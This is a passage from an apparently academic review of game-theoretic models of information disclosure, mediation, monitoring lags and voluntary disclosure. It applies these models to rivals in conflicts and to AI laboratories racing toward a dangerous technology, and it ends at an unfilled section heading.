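People who want to match each other may rely too heavily on public information. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model people who want their actions to be close to both the truth and everyone else's actions. Everyone sees the same noisy public signal, and each person also sees a noisy private one. The public signal is a better guide to what others will do, so people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, and its errors mislead everyone at once.

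If α is the precision of the public signal, β the precision of the private one and r the importance of matching others, people give the public signal a weight of

α/(α + (1 − r)β).

If people place a weight of r = 0.75 on matching others' actions, and the public and private signals have precisions of α = 1 and β = 16, they give the public signal a weight of 20 per cent. Someone who cared only about the truth would give it 6 per cent. The average squared error is 0.080, compared with 0.0625 without a public signal. Laboratories that set their pace by a crude public benchmark, because they expect their rivals to do so, could also rely on it too heavily.

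Svensson (2006), in a comment on the paper, objected that the harm occurs only with implausible numbers. Making the public signal slightly more precise increases the error only if that signal is less than an eighth as precise as the private one, and a public signal as precise as the private one is always better than none. In the example, raising α to 16 reduces the error to 0.0425. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, showed that the result also depends on how much society benefits from coordination. Morris and Shin assume that matching others has no value to society. If two laboratories can avoid a disaster only by pausing together, they may be right to rely on the same public signal.

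The objections make a general case for secrecy hard to defend. Still, Morris and Shin treat errors in both directions as equally bad, but in a race a false alarm and a false reassurance can do very different amounts of damage.

### Outsiders who provoke or calm

Even a public statement that proves nothing can worsen a conflict. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, study two leaders, A and B, who each choose a hawkish action, such as accumulating weapons, or a dovish one. Being hawkish costs a leader c, which the other leader does not know. It brings a benefit μ if the other side is dovish, while a dovish leader loses d if the other side is hawkish. A leader who expects the other to be hawkish with probability p therefore gains

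μ − c + (d − μ)p

by being hawkish. Actions are complements if d is greater than μ and substitutes if it is smaller.

An outsider who knows A's cost, but not B's, then makes a public statement that costs nothing. Everyone knows what the outsider wants. B listens because the statement may reveal something about A, and A listens because B does.

Suppose each leader's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with μ = 0.2 and d = 0.8, so that actions are complements. Without the outsider, each leader is hawkish half the time, and both are dovish 25 per cent of the time. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, a hawkish outsider provokes B only when A's cost is between about 0.55 and 0.68. With a cost in that range, A would be dovish without the outsider but becomes hawkish out of fear of B. After a provocation, A is always hawkish and B is hawkish 80 per cent of the time.

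The outsider's silence also makes matters worse, because B infers from it that A is not one of these wavering moderates. B is then hawkish 58 per cent of the time instead of 50. Overall, the chance that both leaders are dovish falls to about 13 per cent. Both would be better off without the outsider, whatever their costs.

A dovish outsider has no influence here. It would always make whichever statement kept B calmest, so its statements would reveal nothing about A.

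With substitutes, only a dovish outsider has influence. It can hold what Baliga and Sjöström call a peace rally, which shows that A is about to back down. This makes B more hawkish, and A backs down out of fear of B. If μ = 0.8 and d = 0.2 in the example, the chance that both leaders are hawkish falls from 25 to 19 per cent. But the chance that B is hawkish rises from 50 to 61 per cent, and A is worse off whatever its cost.

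Private messages would be useless to either outsider, because each influences A by publicly provoking B. Baliga and Sjöström also assume the outsider always knows A's cost. If B thought the outsider might not know it, the outsider's silence would be less alarming, but an informed outsider would then provoke B more often.

*Fomenting conflict* (2024) considers an outsider who wants to prolong a fight in which each side is waiting for the other to give up. It finds that information meant to keep one side fighting weakens the other's incentive to continue, which may end the conflict early.

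### Mediators who generate evidence

Mediators usually want to calm both sides, but their reassurances work only if the sides believe them. Hennigs (2021), in *Conflict prevention by Bayesian persuasion*, studies a mediator who generates evidence about each side's military strength and commits to sharing it with the opponent. In a 2019 summary of the work, Hennigs presents this as a solution to the credibility problem. The mediator influences the sides by choosing what evidence to generate, and cannot change the results afterwards.

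A simplified example based on the war game in *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015), with numbers from a later experiment, shows how this can work. Two sides dispute a prize worth 100, which war would reduce to 70. In a war, equally strong sides get 35 each, while a strong side facing a weak one gets all 70. In peace, each side gets 50. Each side knows its own strength and has a 50 per cent chance of being strong.

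A weak side always prefers peace. A strong side that knows nothing about its opponent expects 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 70 = 52.5 from war, so it fights. War therefore breaks out whenever at least one side is strong, which happens 75 per cent of the time.

A strong side would accept 50 if it believed that its opponent had at least a 4/7 chance of being strong, because 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50. The mediator can create this belief with an inspection that classes every strong side and three quarters of weak sides as strong. Of 200 opponents, half of them strong, 100 strong ones and 75 weak ones would get that result, so four in seven of those classed as strong are strong. War now breaks out only when a strong side learns that its opponent is weak, which happens 12.5 per cent of the time.

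Strong sides still expect 52.5, so they gain nothing from mediation. Weak sides expect 43.75 instead of 25. This fits Hennigs's finding that weak sides get all the benefit, and that the benefit is larger when war does more damage and when war would be more likely without mediation.

The mediator in this example could publish both results without changing anyone's behaviour. It must commit in advance to disclosure, though, because it would prefer to keep quiet after finding that one side is weak.

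### Mediators who ask in confidence

A mediator who cannot inspect arsenals has to ask the two sides how strong they are, and a weak side has an obvious reason to lie. Hörner and colleagues show that a mediator can obtain honest answers by keeping them confidential and sometimes walking out. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, give the best plan for the numbers above:

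| What the sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70 for the strong side and 30 for the weak one 5/8 of the time, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, and walks out otherwise |

War follows if either side rejects a proposal or the mediator walks out. A weak side that claimed to be strong would get more from a weak opponent but would risk a walkout if its opponent was strong. It expects 43.75 whether it lies or tells the truth, so it is willing to be honest.

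A strong side that receives a 50–50 proposal does not know what its opponent reported. The chance that the opponent is strong is again exactly 4/7, so the strong side is willing to accept. The mediator has no evidence of its own, but it achieves peace 87.5 per cent of the time, the same rate as in the inspection example.

If the two sides talked directly, the opponent would hear a weak side's confession and could then demand 70. A weak side loses less by confessing confidentially, because the opponent sometimes settles for 50 without learning of the weakness. If the mediator's proposals always revealed what the opponent had reported, the mediator could achieve peace at most 80 per cent of the time. Hörner and colleagues prove that mediation does strictly better than one or two rounds of direct talks when war is destructive or the sides are very uncertain about each other. They also find that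 an arbitrator with the power to impose settlements could do no better than the mediator.

These results depend on the mediator being willing to walk out even though a war may follow. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that mediation may otherwise be no better than direct talks. The results also depend on the sides hiding how strong they are. In a similar model by Fey and Ramsay, each side instead hides how much a war would cost it, and confidential mediation has no advantage.

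Mediation can also affect how much the sides arm. In work cited by Casella and colleagues, Meirowitz and colleagues use the same basic model and identify mediation that hides the opponent's report as the only form of dispute resolution that would not encourage more arming and, eventually, more conflict. In an arms race, this effect may matter more than the outcome of any single dispute, but it depends on the sides behaving as the theory predicts.

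### Mediation in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested this with 144 participants, most of them students, in 12 sessions. Players had a 1/2 chance of being strong in half of the sessions and a 1/3 chance in the other half. Each participant played 20 rounds of direct talks and 20 rounds with a computer mediator that followed the best plan, which stayed on display throughout. They also played 20 rounds with another participant as mediator. Partners changed at random from round to round.

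| | Chance of being strong | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted weakness | 1/2 | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| | 1/3 | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Disputes that ended in peace | 1/2 | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| | 1/3 | 49% | 40% | 46% |

Confidentiality made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not make peace more common. In theory, the computer mediator could have achieved peace 87.5 per cent of the time in the first group of sessions and 77.8 per cent in the second.

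In the first group, the plan leaves strong players indifferent between accepting 50 and fighting. If even 10 per cent of weak players claim to be strong, the chance of facing a strong opponent after a 50–50 proposal falls from 57.1 to 56.3 per cent, and strong players should reject every such proposal. In the experiment, strong players who had reported their strength honestly rejected more than a third of these proposals. Peace was therefore more common than the theory predicts when some players lie, but far less common than it would be if everyone were honest.

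A wider margin might help but would not solve everything. When the chance of being strong was 1/3, peace was still much less common than predicted, even though the plan did not hide opponents' reports and a few lies should not have caused strong players to reject proposals. Weak players often claimed to be strong, and the computer then ended the mediation. Some strong players claimed to be weak and then rejected the computer's proposal. They lost nothing by doing this, but it led to more wars.

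The participants were strangers who could not build reputations, whereas governments and professional mediators deal with each other repeatedly. Even so, a plan that requires near-perfect honesty is a risky way to manage an arms race.

### Private knowledge of one's own stakes

An adviser could also help each side understand what it stands to gain. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a standoff that escalates until one side concedes or a disaster occurs. Both sides get 0 from a disaster. If one side concedes, it gets 1 and the other gets 1 plus a benefit. Each side has only a private estimate of its own benefit. If the two sides start out equal, making both estimates more accurate makes peace more likely.

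Suppose the estimates are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Sorokin and Winter's formulas then give an 84 per cent chance of peace. If better information spreads the estimates evenly between 0 and 1, with the same average, the chance rises to 87 per cent. Sides that learn they have little to gain concede sooner, and sides that learn they have a lot to gain hold out longer. The first effect is stronger because one concession ends the standoff.

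In Armstrong and colleagues' race, weak teams cut corners when they learned their own strength. In a standoff, however, a side that learns it has little at stake can end the danger by giving way. Giving each side better knowledge of its own position is therefore more promising in a crisis between armed rivals than in a race to build something first.

Informing only one side is less reliable than informing both. If the sides start out equal, a small improvement in one side's information has half the effect of improving both sides' information. Improving only one side's information can make peace less likely if the sides start out unequal.

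### Telling only one side

Targeted disclosure gives some competitors all the facts and others none. In the effort example with complements, good news raises effort by 4 units if it is public but by only 1 if a single laboratory learns of it. Bad news lowers effort by the same amounts, so average effort is the same whether disclosure is public or targeted. Targeting therefore makes the race steadier but no slower on average, which reduces risk only if surges in effort are especially dangerous.

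Smolin and Yamashita show that targeted disclosure is optimal, whatever the prior odds, in a broad class of games with one unknown fact, symmetric competitors, and quadratic payoffs for both the competitors and the designer who controls what they learn. In one application, investors decide how much to put into a project of uncertain quality, and the designer maximises the expected return by informing exactly one of them. If every investor knew the quality, competition between them would consume a growing share of the return as their number rose. A technological prize might attract too much effort in the same way. But informing one laboratory could also give it a lead that its rivals would rush to close, which the investment model leaves out.

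Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, consider an AI adviser that tries to help a defender but cannot tell defenders from attackers, so both can use its advice. In one of their games, each side searches one of two places for treasure, and they share it if they choose the same place. The defender's expected share rises from 1/2 to 3/4 if only the defender receives the advice, but stays at 1/2 if both sides receive it.

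Partial public disclosure can sometimes avoid this problem. Another game has four equally likely situations. The defender's choice decides the outcome in two of them, and the attacker's choice decides it in the other two. Full disclosure helps each side equally and leaves the defender with 1/2. If the adviser reveals which situation holds when it is one of the defender's two, but does not distinguish between the attacker's two, the defender gets 3/4. The same idea could apply to a race in which some findings are mainly useful for defence, but it would be hard to use if most findings helped both sides. The players in these two games also have no shared interest in avoiding a disaster.

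When the two sides' interests are not completely opposed, a well-meaning adviser can harm the defender. In one example, an attacker that knows the defender is receiving private advice changes its plan, and the defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2. In another, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the adviser can publish proof of which it is. Without an adviser, the attacker launches a minor attack, which leaves the defender with 2. With one, the adviser publishes proof whenever the defender is strong, because this deters the attacker. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, an average of −3.5, so it would have been better off if the adviser could have committed to silence.

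## Seeing a rival slow down: disclosure over time

In most of the models so far, competitors choose once, so they cannot respond to each other. Real races last for years, and a competitor can learn both how capable its rival is and whether that rival is still advancing. News about capability often provokes haste. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, for example, two bitter enemies who discover that they are level take no precautions. Learning what a rival is doing can reduce that haste. A laboratory that would gladly stop if its rival did gains little from a better estimate of the gap between them. It needs to know that its rival would notice if it stopped, and would then stop too.

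Evidence of capability is also evidence of conduct if it arrives often enough and soon enough. A single benchmark score shows how far a laboratory had got by a certain day, while monthly scores also show whether it has slowed down. The monitoring lag, which is the time between a competitor changing course and its rival learning of it, determines how soon the evidence arrives.

### Stopping in full view

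At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh start from these remarks and ask what makes such an agreement hard.

The two firms in the model advance at the same constant speed, and each can stop at any time but cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard λ, the rate at which disaster strikes, depends on the more advanced technology and falls to zero once both firms have stopped. The firms then keep the profits from what they have built.

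Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue. If it continues for a short time dt, all its future profits grow by a proportion G dt, but with probability λ dt it loses them all. It should therefore stop once G no longer exceeds the hazard λ. Let τ be the point at which this first holds for a firm whose rival has stopped level with it.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past τ in any equilibrium. Suppose both are still advancing when they reach τ. If firm A stops, B sees this and knows that A's technology will never change again. The hazard is now at least as large as the gain from advancing, so B stops too, and A gets the payoff from a joint stop at τ. If A continues, its best possible outcome is to advance alone while B stays at τ. A prefers a joint stop to that, so it stops. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, because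 each firm that stops knows the rest will see it and face the same choice.

Instant observation limits the race, but the firms may reach that limit only after the risk of disaster has become high. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, advancing raises the value of the prize at a rate of 0.3 and also wins the firm a larger share of it, which is worth another 0.5 when the firms are level. If the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, the firms reach the limit, τ, when 0.2 × exp(0.4τ) = 0.8, so τ = 3.47. The chance of a disaster before then is 78 per cent. If the firms always split the prize evenly, they would stop at 1.01, where the chance is 22 per cent. Some equilibria may end before 3.47, but none ends before 1.91, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The chance of a disaster by that point is 44 per cent.

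The result also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If each advance left a permanent background hazard, the firms would respond to how fast the hazard was growing instead of how high it was. A severe but constant hazard would never stop them. A higher background hazard could even prolong the race, because the firms would have less of a future to protect by stopping.

### When news of a stop arrives late

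Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random lag that averages 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. Until the news arrives, a firm that has stopped loses profit to a rival that is still advancing, and the hazard continues. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still advancing or has already stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a firm's own advance raises its profit at a rate α = 0.5, its rival's advance lowers it at a rate β = 0.25, the hazard is a constant λ = 1, and firms discount the future at a rate r = 0.1. The hazard exceeds the gain from the start, so both would like to stop at once. That would be worth 10 to each of them, measured in units of current profit. Racing until disaster is worth only 1/(r + λ − α + β), or 1.18. A firm that stops while its rival keeps going until it finds out gets

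(r + ω)/(r(ω + r + λ + β)).

Stopping first is worth less than 1.18 if the detection rate is below

ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β) = 1/15.

Below this detection rate, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium and leads to certain disaster. Each firm keeps racing because its rival would respond too late to make stopping worthwhile. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, so slow detection does not make disaster inevitable.

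A detection rate of 1/15 means an average lag of 15 units of time, which is very long when disaster occurs after one unit on average. Detection must be much faster if the hazard only slightly exceeds the gain and the firms are less patient. With λ = 0.55 and r = 0.3, racing forever is an equilibrium whenever the average lag exceeds 2, which is about the average wait for disaster.

Faster detection rules out racing for ever, but it gives each firm a reason to stop second, because it can then advance a little further while its rival stands still. In the original case with ω = 10, the firm that stops second gains about 0.63 more than the one that stops first. But each firm loses about 7.5 for every unit of time that both keep going, so holding out would use up the whole advantage in less than a tenth of a unit. At ω = 100 the advantage is only 0.07, so there is even less reason to hold out.

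This is why the overshoot, the distance by which the leading firm passes τ, shrinks roughly in proportion to the average lag, 1/ω, once detection is fast. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on the average overshoot that applies to every equilibrium. With these numbers, the limit holds only for detection rates above about 18. It caps the disaster risk at 16 per cent when ω = 100 and at 1.5 per cent when ω = 1,000. The actual risk may be much lower, since these figures allow for the worst equilibrium.

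### Trust and faster detection

The model so far assumes that each firm is certain the other will respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh then set trust, the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop, below one. This doubt matters a great deal because one firm that never stops is enough to make disaster certain.

Two firms that are both willing to stop racing can stop together at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow. If they agree to stop together, each is tempted to carry on a little longer until it has proof that the other has stopped. Faster detection makes this waiting less dangerous, so an agreed stop becomes harder to sustain and needs more trust. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, so faster detection makes stopping first more attractive and reduces the trust it needs.

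If the firms trust each other too little for either an agreed stop or stopping first, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. If they have enough trust for an agreed stop but not for stopping first, willing firms may stop immediately or race for ever, depending on what each expects of the other. If they have enough trust for stopping first, the chance that two willing firms race for ever is at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)², where ℓ is the odds that a rival is willing to stop and ℓ̄ is the odds needed for stopping first. When ℓ is twice ℓ̄, that chance is at most one in four.

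The same level of trust may fall in a different zone as detection improves. Fudenberg and Koh give a case with odds of 0.09, or a trust of about 8 per cent. An agreed stop is possible until ω reaches about 0.43. Both firms then always race until ω reaches about 1.79, when stopping first becomes worthwhile. If trust is that low and accurate, both firms are willing to stop in fewer than one race in a hundred. Disaster is certain in all other races, so the speed of detection hardly affects the overall risk.

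The effect matters more when the hazard only slightly exceeds the gain. The next table applies their formulas with λ = 0.55, r = 0.3 and trust at 78 per cent, so both firms are willing to stop in about 61 per cent of races.

| Average lag | Trust needed for an agreed stop | Trust needed for stopping first | Two willing firms at 78% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | No level is enough | May stop at once or race for ever |
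| 2 | 79% | No level is enough | Always race for ever |
| 0.5 | 91% | 48% | Race for ever at most 7% of the time |

Halving the lag from 4 to 2 removes the only equilibrium in which the firms stop. The shorter lag reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, enough to undermine an agreement. But rivals still respond too slowly for a firm to gain by stopping first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, even though a large one would help.

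### Slowing down and speeding up again

Laboratories that pause can usually start again, and Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their limit on the race no longer holds if they do. Threats to resume could keep firms racing past τ, or lead them to stop well before it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published less than two months later, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and change it at any time.

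The model also includes a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that have to cope with the technology. The threshold advances at a constant speed g, below 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability is above it. Once the leader passes it, both firms face a hazard until the threshold catches up, even if they pause. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

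Take two level firms on the threshold, with α, β and r defined as before. If both pace, their profits grow at a rate g(α − β) without danger, which is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) to each. If both race, their profits grow faster, at a rate α − β, but they face a hazard. The paper summarises this hazard, which may rise as they get further ahead of safety, by an effective hazard λ, the constant hazard that would make the race worth the same. Racing is then worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)), so pacing is better for both if

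λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

A firm may still refuse to slow down alone. Against a rival that always races, a leader that slows to the speed of the threshold gives up growth at a rate (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard for a while. This is worthwhile only if

λ > (1 − g)α.

The two cutoffs define three ranges, at least when firms base their choices only on current capabilities and the current threshold. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium but permanent joint pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

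In the paper's numerical case, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so either outcome is possible. Two level firms get 0.40 each from pacing and 0.345 each from racing, in units of current profit. If one firm is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 and slows to the threshold's speed, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader gets 0.370 if the rival then paces too, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again. It would have got 0.345 by racing from the beginning, so slowing down is better only if the rival paces after catching up.

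Parity plays a different role here than in the static race. In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard advances at full speed while the leader waits, and once they are level, both settle into a safe pace. News that the gap is closing would therefore signal that joint restraint is near, and the leader would have no reason to be alarmed by it.

Restraint has to start early enough. In the same case, two firms that are level with each other pause if they are no more than about 0.65 above the threshold, and race if they are further above it. At 0.65 they have little to gain from waiting, because the threshold would take 1.3 units of time to catch up and the chance of a disaster in that time would be over 90 per cent.

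### Progress hidden until deployment

The simplest way to sustain pacing is for both firms to threaten to race forever if either departs from the agreed speed. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore also considers firms whose capabilities stay hidden, and affect neither profits nor danger, until a fixed time L after development. This delay resembles the gap between an AI company's internal models and its released ones.

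A firm that cheats can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead and the extra profits after the rival starts racing too. When pacing is better than racing but the hazard is too low to make a firm slow down alone, the threat of the rival racing deters cheating only if the detection lag is at most L*.

L* is sensitive to the danger. With the values of α, β, r and g from the numerical case and a constant hazard above the threshold, L* is 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, long enough for a firm that cheats to gain a lead of about 0.30. At a hazard of 0.6, L* is only 0.09. If the hazard is 1 or more, pacing is possible with any lag, and if it is below 0.5, no lag is short enough. Prompt disclosure is therefore most important for technologies of moderate danger, where firms would like to cooperate but have a strong incentive to cheat.

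Both firms can gain by committing to reveal their progress before deployment. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that an outside evaluator working inside each firm could report that progress. This would not guarantee restraint, because racing by both firms is also an equilibrium, however long or short the disclosure lag. Each firm would still have to expect the other to cooperate.

### Knowing one's own stakes

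Once both firms in a race want to stop, but each would rather the other stopped first, they are in a standoff like the one Sorokin and Winter study. There, rivals who start out equal are more likely to make peace if each privately knows more about its own stakes, even though neither learns anything about the other.

The increase can be large when the stakes are uncertain. If conceding safely is worth 1 and each side's benefit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, the chance of peace is 29 per cent when both sides know only the average benefit and 53 per cent when each knows its own benefit exactly.

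The improvement comes from greater variation in the two sides' plans, not from greater caution. Each side plans how much cumulative hazard to bear before conceding, and the standoff ends at the lower of the two plans. Better knowledge makes the plans more varied without changing their average, so the lower plan falls on average. For example, if both sides always plan to bear 1 unit, the standoff lasts until 1. If each side is independently and equally likely to plan for 0 or 2, the lower plan is 0 in three cases out of four and 2 in the fourth, an average of 0.5.

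The static race differs on both counts. Teams are safest when they do not know their own capability, because knowing it makes them less careful on average, and the race goes on if one of them gives up. The knowledge itself is also different, since a team in the static race learns how strong it is, while a side in the standoff learns how much it wants to win.

Better information can make peace less likely when one side starts out better informed than the other. Suppose both sides' benefits lie between 0 and 1, and one side knows its own benefit exactly while the other knows little more than the average. In the equilibrium that Sorokin and Winter select, the poorly informed side gives way almost immediately, and the chance of peace is above 99.99 per cent. If that side also learns its own benefit exactly, the chance falls to 87 per cent. Peace is more likely in the first case because the poorly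 informed side concedes to nearly everyone, to its own disadvantage. When rivals start out equally informed, the effect of a large improvement in only one side's information is still unknown. Sorokin and Winter searched numerically for a case in which it makes peace less likely and found none, but they have not proved that no such case exists.

Their theorem also requires the two sides' benefits to be independent, so it does not cover news about something both sides value, such as how much oil lies under a disputed seabed. It does not apply to news that arrives during a crisis either, because a side that expects a better estimate soon may hold out for it.

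In this model, measures that make escalation less dangerous do not change the chance of peace. Sorokin and Winter give hotlines, wider buffer zones and better early warning as examples. If these only slow the build-up of danger, both sides escalate further before conceding and end up running the same risk. They could still help in other ways, for instance by limiting the damage from a disaster.

### Laggards who give up

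Seeing what a rival is doing supports restraint only when competitors have some reason to want restraint. Without a shared danger, making effort visible increases total effort, as in the contests of *Optimal Sequential Contests*. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* reports that firms in multi-stage research races, like those in single-stage contests, try hardest when they are close together. Progress reports can therefore speed up a close race, and in a lopsided one they may persuade the laggard to give up.

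Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, analyse a two-stage all-pay contest in which the competitors learn something about each other's effort after the first stage. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and one competitor has made an effort of 0.4 while the other has made none. If both know this, each adds nothing in the second stage with a probability of 0.4, equal to the size of the lead. Otherwise, each brings its total effort to a random level between 0.4 and 1. Overall, the leader's total averages 0.58 and the laggard's 0.42. Their combined average equals the value of the prize, as it would if neither had made an early effort. In equilibrium, the choice of feedback changes who makes the effort and when, but not the average combined effort.

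In their experiment, participants received full feedback, only their rank, or only whether the rival's effort had passed one of two cutoffs. They spent more than the theory predicts in every case, and the type of feedback made no detectable difference to total spending. Small leads did not discourage the participants who were behind, and larger leads discouraged them less than predicted. Participants who spent more in the first stage also tended to spend more in the second, as if to justify spending they could not recover.

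When nobody knows whether the goal is achievable, laggards have another reason to stop. Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare point out in *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests* that this doubt may lead competitors to abandon a feasible goal. In a model by Bimpikis and colleagues, news of a rival's progress can reduce the doubt, and its timing and content strongly affect both the chance of success and how long success takes. A sponsor of useful research would want to announce progress before competitors give up, but if the technology is dangerous, the same announcement could revive a race that was about to end.

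## Voluntary disclosure, secrecy and bluff

In most races, governments and companies decide what to show about themselves, rather than a neutral designer, and they usually decide after learning how strong they are. A leader may show its strength to discourage a rival, or hide it to avoid alarming one. A laggard may hide its weakness to deter an attack, or advertise it so that the leader relaxes.

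### Why silence can give a competitor away

Under some conditions, competitors cannot keep their strength secret even though nobody forces them to disclose it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and economists call it unravelling. Suppose a state's strength is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the state wants its rival to believe it is as strong as possible. If states never disclosed evidence of their strength, the rival would assume the average, 2.5. A state with a strength of 3 or 4 would therefore disclose its evidence. The rival would then conclude that a silent state had a strength of 1 or 2, so a state with a strength of 2 would disclose as well. Only a state with a strength of 1 would then stay silent, and the rival could infer its strength from its silence.

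The argument requires that the rival can check the evidence and knows that it exists. Suppose strength can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and there is only a 50 per cent chance that a state has tested its own. A silent state may have nothing to show, so its rival does not assume the worst. In equilibrium, states with evidence hide it if their strength is below 0.41, and the rival puts the average strength of silent states at 0.41. A weak state can therefore hide a bad result by keeping the test itself secret.

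In a race, the premise most likely to fail is that every state wants to look strong. Take strengths of 1 to 4 again, but suppose half of all states want to look strong, half want to look weak, and the rival cannot tell which is which. Those that want to look strong disclose strengths of 3 and 4, and those that want to look weak disclose strengths of 1 and 2. The silent states are weak ones that want to look strong and strong ones that want to look weak. Their average strength is 2.5, the same as for all states, so the rival learns nothing from silence and unravelling stops.

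### What competitors reveal when luck matters

Unravelling can still occur if competitors want to look strong or weak for the same reason. In the lottery contest described earlier, A values the prize at 1 and only B knows B's value, v. B's payoff is (√v − √a)², where a is A's effort, so B always gains when A eases off. A exerts effort of 0.25 if it knows that B is its equal, but only 0.16 if it knows that v is 4 or 1/4. If A knows only that v is either 1 or 4, it exerts 0.21, and if it knows only that v is either 1 or 1/4, it exerts 0.18.

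B therefore proves its value whenever it differs from A's, to discourage A if B is stronger and to reassure A if B is weaker. If B stays silent, A can infer that the two are level, which is the only thing B would like to hide.

Ewerhart and Lareida (2024) prove a similar result in *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests* for contests in which both sides have private information. If one side is the favourite whatever the exact strengths, full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome. The weakest possible underdog reveals itself to calm the favourite, and the strongest possible favourite reveals itself to discourage the underdog. Anyone who stays silent is then known not to be one of these extremes, so the next weakest underdog and the next strongest favourite have the same reason to disclose.

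The result may fail if the two sides' likely strengths are too similar, or if competitors can commit to a policy in advance. Ewerhart and Lareida also find that claims without proof have no effect, even if a trusted mediator passes them on. Each competitor would make whatever claim led its rival to put in the least effort, so the rival would learn nothing from the claim. Mediators could do better in the dispute over a prize worth 100 because they could propose a settlement, whereas these contests leave nothing to negotiate.

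When voluntary disclosure unravels, it has the same effect as full disclosure, so it slows the lottery contest when v is 1 or 4 but speeds it up when v is 1 or 1/4. The faster contest harms both sides on average, with B's expected payoff falling from 0.166 to 0.130 and A's from 0.459 to 0.445, although a weak B gains by disclosing. Ewerhart and Grünseis (2018), in *Voluntary disclosure in unfair contests*, an earlier version of the same research, likewise find that unravelling can leave both sides worse off than if neither could disclose anything. They also find that a disclosure meant to calm or discourage a rival sometimes has the opposite effect.

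B would choose differently if it had to settle on a policy before learning its own value. It would disclose when v might be 4, because this raises its expected payoff from 1.328 to 1.405, and stay silent when v might be 1/4. Both choices slow the race. This fits Denter and Sisak's finding that voluntary disclosure usually causes less wasteful competition than compulsory disclosure.

Weakness is also much harder to prove than strength, since a competitor can fail a test on purpose. If B can prove only strength, a weak B can no longer show that it differs from an equal one, and the harmful unravelling does not happen. When v can be 1/4, 1 or 4, only the strongest B discloses its strength, which has the same effect as the disclosure rule that made this race slowest. So a designer who wanted to slow this particular race could leave disclosure to B, provided B could not prove weakness.

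### What competitors hide when the greater effort always wins

Competitors have much less reason to disclose in an all-pay contest. Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in *Information Sharing in Contests*, study two firms that each decide whether to share evidence of how much they value a prize. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give a firm these expected profits:

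| | Rival shares | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 0.167 | 0.110 |
| Firm stays silent | 0.227 | 0.167 |

A firm does better to stay silent whatever its rival does, because a rival that knows how much the firm values winning can judge how much effort it needs to beat it. The same is true when the private information is about the cost of effort, which is closer to capability. But a binding agreement to share would leave average profits unchanged and cut total effort from 0.333 to 0.278. In their 2010 draft, Kovenock and colleagues add that firms would strictly prefer the agreement under common forms of risk aversion. A regulator who wanted to slow such a race could therefore propose a reciprocal exchange, but could not expect either firm to disclose first.

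Exchanging evidence about each firm's own stake would slow a race down, but exchanging evidence about the value of a technology can speed it up if the technology is worth the same to both firms. Suppose that value is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1, and each firm knows one of them. Total effort averages 0.67 if neither firm shares its number, 0.83 if one does and 1 if both do. The firms would not agree to an exchange, because they make no profit if both share.

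If the firms decide whether to share after learning their values, there is one equilibrium in which both stay silent and another in which both share. In the sharing equilibrium, each firm believes that a silent rival values the prize exactly as much as it does itself, and competes fiercely in response. This equilibrium is fragile because a firm that expects this response is no worse off staying silent.

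Ewerhart and Grünseis describe their result as the opposite of the one for contests without luck, but luck may not fully explain the difference. The firms in the all-pay contest look alike before they learn their values, whereas unravelling in the lottery contest requires a clear favourite when both sides have private information.

### Secret arming and deliberate ambiguity

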